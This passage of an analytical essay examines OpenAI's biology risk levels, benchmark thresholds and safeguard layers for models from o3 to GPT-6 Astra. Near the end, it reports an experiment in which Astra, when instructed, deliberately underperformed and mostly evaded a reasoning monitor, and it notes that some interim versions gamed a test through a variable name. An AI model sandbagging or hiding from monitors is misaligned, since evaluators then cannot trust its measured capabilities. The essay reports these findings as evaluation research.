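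These replies defend the July decision fairly well, but the April decision less well. If OpenAI was right to take precautions with a model that might have crossed the threshold, it needed a reason to think o3 had not crossed it. The early safeguards on o3 suggest that the company saw much of the same danger. But because o3 was officially below High, OpenAI could release it without producing a Safeguards Report or concluding that its protections sufficiently minimised the risk.

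OpenAI did not reclassify its earlier models in July. In a table comparing safety training, it still described o4-mini as "not a High capability model in biology", but it did not describe o3, the closer comparison, that way.

### Can outsiders check the decision?

OpenAI publishes no cut-off for High on any of its biology tests, so outsiders cannot check whether a score should have led to that level. This goes further than keeping dangerous questions secret, because a cut-off is only a percentage and contains no biology.

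OpenAI has been somewhat more informative about hacking. In the deep research card, it reported that the model's results passed its indicator threshold for Medium but not the one for High, though it did not disclose the thresholds. OpenAI gives no comparable statement for the individual biology tests in the cards for deep research, o3 and o4-mini, or ChatGPT agent.

There is a reasonable case for relying on judgement. Leaked answers can inflate a score, and tests can stop distinguishing between models. A fixed cut-off would also have left out some of the most worrying evidence about ChatGPT agent, which came from experts' conversations with it. If OpenAI had classified models as High once they beat the median expert on ProtocolQA, o3 would have been High because of a score OpenAI later withdrew, and ChatGPT agent would have been below High.

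Outsiders may also have less need to check a decision that errs on the side of caution. If ChatGPT agent was not really High, the main downside was some unnecessary safeguards. Decisions that place a model below the threshold need the most checking, because a mistake there could expose people to serious danger. But OpenAI makes those decisions by the same process and discloses just as little about them. That process was flexible enough for OpenAI to treat ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence, so OpenAI could also place a later model below High on similar evidence.

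OpenAI could publish the cut-offs and still use its judgement. If the Safety Advisory Group departed from them, it would explain why, and readers could decide whether the explanation was convincing.

### Did the safeguards decide the timing?

Another, less flattering explanation for the July timing is that OpenAI had an incentive to keep describing its models as "on the cusp" until its safeguards were ready. Under version 2, OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. If the Safety Advisory Group had declared o3 High in April, OpenAI would have had to show that its safeguards were already good enough or hold the model back.

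The order of events fits this explanation. In February, OpenAI said it was intensifying its work on safeguards. In April, it released o3 with a new monitor for biological and chemical risks. In June, it said running such systems on models like o3 had helped it "work out the kinks" in its procedures for human review. Twenty-nine days later, it treated a model as High.

OpenAI had also set itself a demanding standard. According to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), a company representative said that OpenAI needed "near perfection" and that people had to quickly catch whatever the automated systems missed. Meeting that standard before releasing o3 might have meant a long delay.

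But the same events fit an innocent explanation. A company that expects its models to cross a threshold ought to build the safeguards beforehand, and if it plans well, the safeguards and the model will be ready at the same time. OpenAI also wasn't the only company taking precautions around then. Axios notes that Anthropic activated new protections in May, when it released Claude 4, because of the risk that the model could aid biological and nuclear threats.

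Both explanations could be partly true. By July, OpenAI had done much of the work of building its safeguards, so applying them to another product probably cost less than it would have in April. Weaker evidence is enough to justify a precaution that costs less. In the earlier calculation, if the cost fell from 1 unit to 0.2, the safeguards would be worthwhile at a probability of 0.1% instead of 0.5%. So a precaution that had seemed too expensive in April could be sensible in July, even if the models were equally dangerous.

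OpenAI's framework does not provide for that reasoning, though. The level is supposed to depend on what a model can do, not on whether its safeguards are ready. The cards omit two internal records that would help show how much the timing depended on capability: the indicative thresholds OpenAI had set by April, and the Capabilities Reports on o3 and ChatGPT agent.

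## What changes once a model is treated as High

Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework allowed OpenAI to release ChatGPT agent as a High model only with adequate safeguards. To design them, the company had to work out where in a biological attack a model's help would matter most, so it broke the process down a second time, into what it calls a "weaponization lifecycle".

### From test stages to an attacker's lifecycle

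OpenAI developed the lifecycle with specialists in biosecurity, virology and computational biology, and a wider group that included SecureBio reviewed it. The work began with scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a biological agent, a route to an attack and an estimate of the harm. OpenAI focused on scenarios that were plausible with current science and in which AI substantially helped the attacker. It then listed dozens of tactics and practices across the phases of an attack and looked for points where someone would turn to a model.

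| | Five test stages | Lifecycle |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To measure what a model knows | To decide what help to withhold |
| Detail | Five broad stages | Dozens of tactics and practices |
| Attacker | None specified | States, terrorist groups and individuals |
| Time | One answer to one question | Weeks or months of use |
| Weighting | The same 20% mark for every stage | Critical and semi-critical steps singled out |

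Critical steps are necessary and common to many types of attacker, and AI helps substantially with them. The term is unrelated to the Critical capability level. Semi-critical steps are also common, and AI helps with them, but some attackers could do without them.

OpenAI can use the distinction to see where withholding help does the most good. In a rule-out test, it looks for a kind of help that an attacker needs and the model cannot give. When the model can give such help, a safeguard at a critical step is meant to achieve the same result by blocking it. If the safeguard works, the attacker has to find that help elsewhere, however useful the model is at other steps.

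The definition would work less well as a measure of danger. A step counts as critical only if AI already plays a central part in it, so the list would leave out a step where current models help little, even if the next model helped much more. OpenAI also built the lifecycle around one kind of known virus, and other threats may have different critical steps. It promises to revisit its assumptions about attackers and about what AI can do for them.

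OpenAI does not publish the critical steps or say how many there are, so readers can't tell how many of them the written test questions cover. In August 2025, SecureBio matched parts of its manual testing of GPT-5 to steps in OpenAI's internal account, but OpenAI did not publish results for individual steps.

### Three categories of content

OpenAI used this work to sort biological content into three categories, which it then used to train ChatGPT agent and to monitor its answers.

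| Category | What it covers | What OpenAI trained the model to do |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weaponization | Help that is unlikely to have any legitimate use | Refuse every request |
| High-risk dual use | Help that makes a real difference to engineering or handling infectious agents, including for vaccines | Give no detailed, actionable help |
| Low-risk dual use | General explanations that would not equip anyone to do laboratory work | Give general answers |

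An answer about any of the five stages, such as magnification, could fall into any of these categories, depending on how specific and useful it is. A stage score measures how much a model knows about that part of the process, but not how much of that knowledge OpenAI should withhold.

OpenAI uses several layers of safeguards. Besides training the model, it runs a fast classifier that detects content about biology and a slower reasoning model that categorizes each answer and determines whether the user may see it. On deliberately difficult examples, the reasoning model caught 84% of the content it was meant to catch, and about a third of what it flagged was harmless. Automated systems and specialists also review accounts, and OpenAI can ban users or, in extreme cases, notify the police. Other controls protect the helpful-only version from theft, and OpenAI pays selected outside researchers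 to look for weaknesses.

Reviewing accounts matters because an attacker would have to keep returning to the model. Suppose someone makes 60 independent dangerous requests and the safeguards block each one 99% of the time. The chance that at least one gets through is:

1 − 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.45

If each request also has a 5% chance of getting the account banned, the chance of a ban by the end is:

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

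Repeated attempts therefore help the attacker but also make him easier to detect. The figures are invented. Someone using several accounts would be harder to detect, so OpenAI also tries to recognise banned users who return.

OpenAI can draw the line between the categories differently for different users. Its *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) covers a life sciences research model trained not to refuse sophisticated biology questions. The model still refuses requests for help with weapons, but no automated system blocks its answers in real time. OpenAI relies mainly on vetting the organisations that use it. OpenAI treated both this model and ChatGPT agent as High, but GPT-Rosalind-5.5 has far fewer users and looser limits, so readers can't infer a model's protections from its level alone.

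### Why OpenAI kept testing

OpenAI continued to treat its leading models as High after July 2025. In the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published three weeks after the ChatGPT agent card, OpenAI again reported no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice. It said GPT-5 remained "on the cusp" of that ability and that it was applying the label mainly to prepare for later updates. Its reason for the label had therefore shifted from the current model's abilities to the possible abilities of later models. SecureBio found GPT-5 about as capable as o3, which OpenAI had placed below High four months earlier.

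| Model | Date | OpenAI's conclusion in biology |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Treated as High, though still "on the cusp" |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | Treated as High, "as we did for GPT-5" |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Treated as High |
| GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | June 2026 | Test results met the High threshold and fell below Critical |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Treated as High as a precaution, and not Critical |

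Even if OpenAI will apply High safeguards regardless of the results, tests can help it compare models and decide how strict the safeguards should be. After extra training in biology, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored as high as GPT-5.5 or higher on every test except virology troubleshooting. Tests can also show that a model is approaching Critical.

The High label may also change. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says in one place that Astra "reaches" the High level and in another that OpenAI is treating the model as High as a precaution. It adds that laboratory studies of uplift "may ultimately change this conclusion". The precautionary wording fits the evidence better, because all the new scores OpenAI gives in support of the label come from written tests.

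### The last appearance of the five-stage questions

In August 2025, OpenAI reported that a helpful-only GPT-5, answering the long-form questions, seemed able to bring together sensitive information across all five stages. The last card to include these questions appears to be OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), dated 18 November, which reports only that the model refused all of them.

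The biology section of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 system card (December 2025) opens with the virology questions, whereas earlier cards listed the long-form questions first. The section in the GPT-5.3-Codex card (February 2026) has four tests and does not include the long-form set. The GPT-5.5 card also lists virology first, followed by ProtocolQA.

OpenAI does not seem to have explained the change. In the Astra card, it gives reasons for retiring two other biology tests but does not mention the long-form questions. The refusals may explain it. In February 2026, OpenAI wrote that it counts refusals as successes when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, so that safety training cannot make a model look less capable than it is. Under that rule, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would score 100% on the long-form questions without answering any of them. A helpful-only version would have given a real score,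 but OpenAI had already called the test close to saturated in January 2025.

No single test replaced the long-form questions. OpenAI now bases its High tests on the hypothesis that learning laboratory skills is one of the main bottlenecks for novices, "especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting". This focus is reasonable, given how often the novices in the 153-person trial failed at practical work. But it leaves only one test that covers all five stages, the multiple-choice set that OpenAI built with Gryphon, and OpenAI is considering retiring that as well. If it does, none of its regular High tests will cover every stage, and a model could become much better at helping with acquisition, for example, without scoring higher on any of them.

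### TroubleshootingBench

OpenAI introduced TroubleshootingBench with GPT-5, while still reporting results on the long-form questions. Scientists with doctorates in virology, genetics, microbiology or protein engineering wrote down protocols they had used in the laboratory. If a protocol came from a publication, they had to change several steps. For each protocol, they wrote three questions, each of which introduced a subtle or realistic mistake and described the failed result. After other experts reviewed the material, the benchmark had 52 protocols and 156 short-answer questions.

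This design avoids one of the main weaknesses of ProtocolQA, which uses published protocols with mistakes that OpenAI calls "egregious". A model can't look up the correct version of a protocol that has never been online, and subtle mistakes are probably closer to those a novice would make. Like ProtocolQA, however, the test uses planted mistakes and describes the failure for the model.

Twelve other scientists with doctorates took the test to provide a baseline. OpenAI uses their 80th percentile, 36.4%, as its indicative threshold. With only 12 people, that figure depends mostly on the third-best score. If the 12 were a random sample of such scientists, the 80th percentile for the whole population could plausibly be anywhere from just above the group's median score to above its best score.

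GPT-5 had the highest score in its own card, one percentage point above o3. In November 2025, OpenAI reported 40% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, counting refusals as successes. By September 2026, Astra scored 48.4%, or 63.5% with refusals counted. The margin of error on the lower of those two figures is about 8 points:

1.96 × √(0.484 × 0.516 ÷ 156) ≈ 0.078

If a model tended to get all three questions on a protocol right or all three wrong, the margin would be nearer 14 points, and Astra's lead over the threshold would be within it.

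OpenAI now thinks TroubleshootingBench may be approaching saturation and is considering retiring it, 13 months after introducing it. As with the long-form questions, OpenAI probably means that the test no longer gives reassurance, not that scores are near the maximum. Models have only recently begun to score well above the experts, so the test could still be useful for comparing models.

### The newest scores on the older tests

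For Astra, OpenAI published an indicative threshold for each of its four High tests, which it had not done in the system cards up to ChatGPT agent. Astra exceeded three of the four thresholds.

| Test | Threshold | Reported score | Refusals counted as correct | Refusals left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio virology questions | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% | About 60% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% | About 43% |
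| Gryphon tacit knowledge set | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% | About 86% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% | About 57% |

The last column is not from OpenAI. It assumes that the refused questions had earned no credit and that Astra would have done as well on them as on the rest. The tacit knowledge set has 60 questions, so the two published scores imply 38 correct answers and 16 refusals:

38 ÷ (60 − 16) ≈ 0.86

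Astra passes this test only if refusals are counted as correct or left out. With 44 answered questions, the margin of error is about 10 points, so a true score below 80% is possible. Counting refusals as correct gives an upper bound, which is sensible for a safety decision but a poor way to compare models. OpenAI attributes the very large jumps in some of Astra's scores mostly to more frequent refusals rather than greater ability. Among earlier models, refusal rates on this set ranged from 0.1% for GPT-5.2-Codex to 30% for another version of GPT-5.2.

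OpenAI could avoid the problem by reporting these tests for a helpful-only version of the model, as it did for most of Astra's Critical tests. It seemed to promise this in version 2 of the framework, when it stopped testing capability on models with safeguards.

For GPT-5, OpenAI adopted a harder virology test than the one in its cards up to July 2025. A model now has to select every correct statement and no incorrect ones. A random guess succeeds one time in 16 with four statements and one time in 1,024 with ten. The human baseline in OpenAI's cards fell from 40% to 22.1% with the change, which suggests that guessing had inflated the old figure. Astra's 55.8% is therefore a much stronger result than the 55% that deep research scored in February 2025.

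ProtocolQA is the only High test that Astra failed. Astra scored 41.4%, just below the median scientist's 42%, although it passes that mark if refusals are counted or left out. OpenAI describes the 54% threshold as the experts' 80th percentile, but from February to November 2025 it called the same figure their consensus. These are different statistics, and OpenAI does not explain the change.

OpenAI also gives no rule for combining the four results. In cybersecurity, it said in February 2026 that it could not rule out High capability for GPT-5.3-Codex because the model was its first to pass the thresholds on all three tests. Earlier models had missed at least one and stayed below High. In biology, however, missing one of the four thresholds did not change whether a model was treated as High. The virology threshold alone also does not separate the models OpenAI treats as High from o3, the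 last one it did not, because o3 scored 42% in SecureBio's own run of the test and would have passed today's 31% threshold.

### SecureBio's assessment of Astra

SecureBio tested pre-release versions of Astra with the safeguard classifiers off. It measured knowledge on the ordinary pre-release version and left out questions the model refused to answer, so the scores in the table may be somewhat distorted if Astra refused the hardest ones.

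| SecureBio test | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5, pre-release | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 41.4% | 52.0% | Not given | 57.8% |
| Human pathogens | 53.7% | 64.7% | 66.5% | 65.9% |
| World-Class Biology | 47.6% | 53.2% | 67.6% | 61.6% |

Astra's virology score was the highest that SecureBio had seen, and its 16-point gain over GPT-5 in 13 months is too large to be due to chance. Its apparent decline on World-Class Biology could be due to chance, since that test has only 96 questions and the margin of error on such a difference is about 14 points. SecureBio's later comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol implies that GPT-5.5 scored roughly 59% on that test, which is higher than the pre-release GPT-5.5 scored, perhaps because SecureBio had by then tested another version.

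Progress was clearer in work that a model does itself on a computer. SecureBio asked models to rebuild biological AI tools from published papers, and Astra's helpful-only version reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same six tasks. The Astra versions were also the first models to complete a protein design task within SecureBio's limits on time and computing. A year earlier, ChatGPT agent could not install the design software it needed. On a task about a biosecurity control, Astra's average score barely changed, but one of its answers was the first to receive full marks, though SecureBio's experts doubted that it would work efficiently and reliably in practice.

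These gains probably matter more for experts than for novices. When SecureBio assessed GPT-5.5 in April 2026, three of its scientists questioned the model for about 22 hours. SecureBio concluded that the model's answers tended to stay conceptual, which probably limited their value to novices, but that the model could still help experienced people plan a project and find its difficult points. Under version 2, such help counts towards a level only if the threat is novel and highly dangerous.

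### Watching for Critical in biology

OpenAI does not say in any of these cards that a model is Critical in biology. It said in June 2026 that GPT-Rosalind-5.5 fell below that threshold. In September it said that Astra did not need to be treated as Critical in biology, although Astra was its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity.

The conclusion about Astra rests largely on four tests, three of them new. In each, the model must predict the results of real experiments, most of them unpublished, from partial data. OpenAI chose experiments that pose little danger themselves but require skills that might also help someone design a new threat.

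| What the model predicts | Threshold | Astra's best score | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well variants of a gene-therapy carrier assemble | 0.600 | 0.528 | 0.529 |
| How changes to a human protein affect its function | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| How viral proteins interact with animal cells | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| How a virus of bacteria evolves (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 | Not given |

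OpenAI makes a rule-out argument for the human protein test. The task is more constrained than designing something new, so a poor result may indicate that the model is not close to Critical. That is plausible where Astra fell well short. It is less convincing for the gene-therapy carrier, where a simple, freely available model scores 0.288. Astra has covered about three-quarters of the distance from there to the threshold:

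(0.528 − 0.288) ÷ (0.600 − 0.288) ≈ 0.77

OpenAI calls the thresholds preliminary and expects to change them. For the three new tests, it drew on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. OpenAI has given inconsistent figures for two older thresholds. In June, it proposed 50% as the level of concern on a test of protein binding and 80% on a test of DNA design. In September, when it retired both tests, it listed their past thresholds as 30% and 90%. Astra scored 0% and 11%, below both sets of figures, so the discrepancy does not affect the verdict.

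The 0% is odd, though, because the protein test had one correct answer among five candidates, so naming one at random would succeed 20% of the time. Astra may have named several candidates or none, because OpenAI had not told it how many were correct. Some interim versions inferred the number from the name of a variable in the test environment, which is one reason OpenAI retired the test.

A low score could also be deliberate. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had failed on purpose. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that did this covertly. OpenAI has not reported that Astra underperformed on the biology tests without being told to,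 but the experiment weakens any argument that a model lacks a capability because it failed a test.

The four tests also cover only part of the Critical threshold. All four concern design, although OpenAI names creative ideation as another bottleneck. None covers the other route to Critical, which is completing the full engineering or synthesis cycle without human intervention. SecureBio's computer tasks come closer to testing that, and Astra improved most clearly on them.
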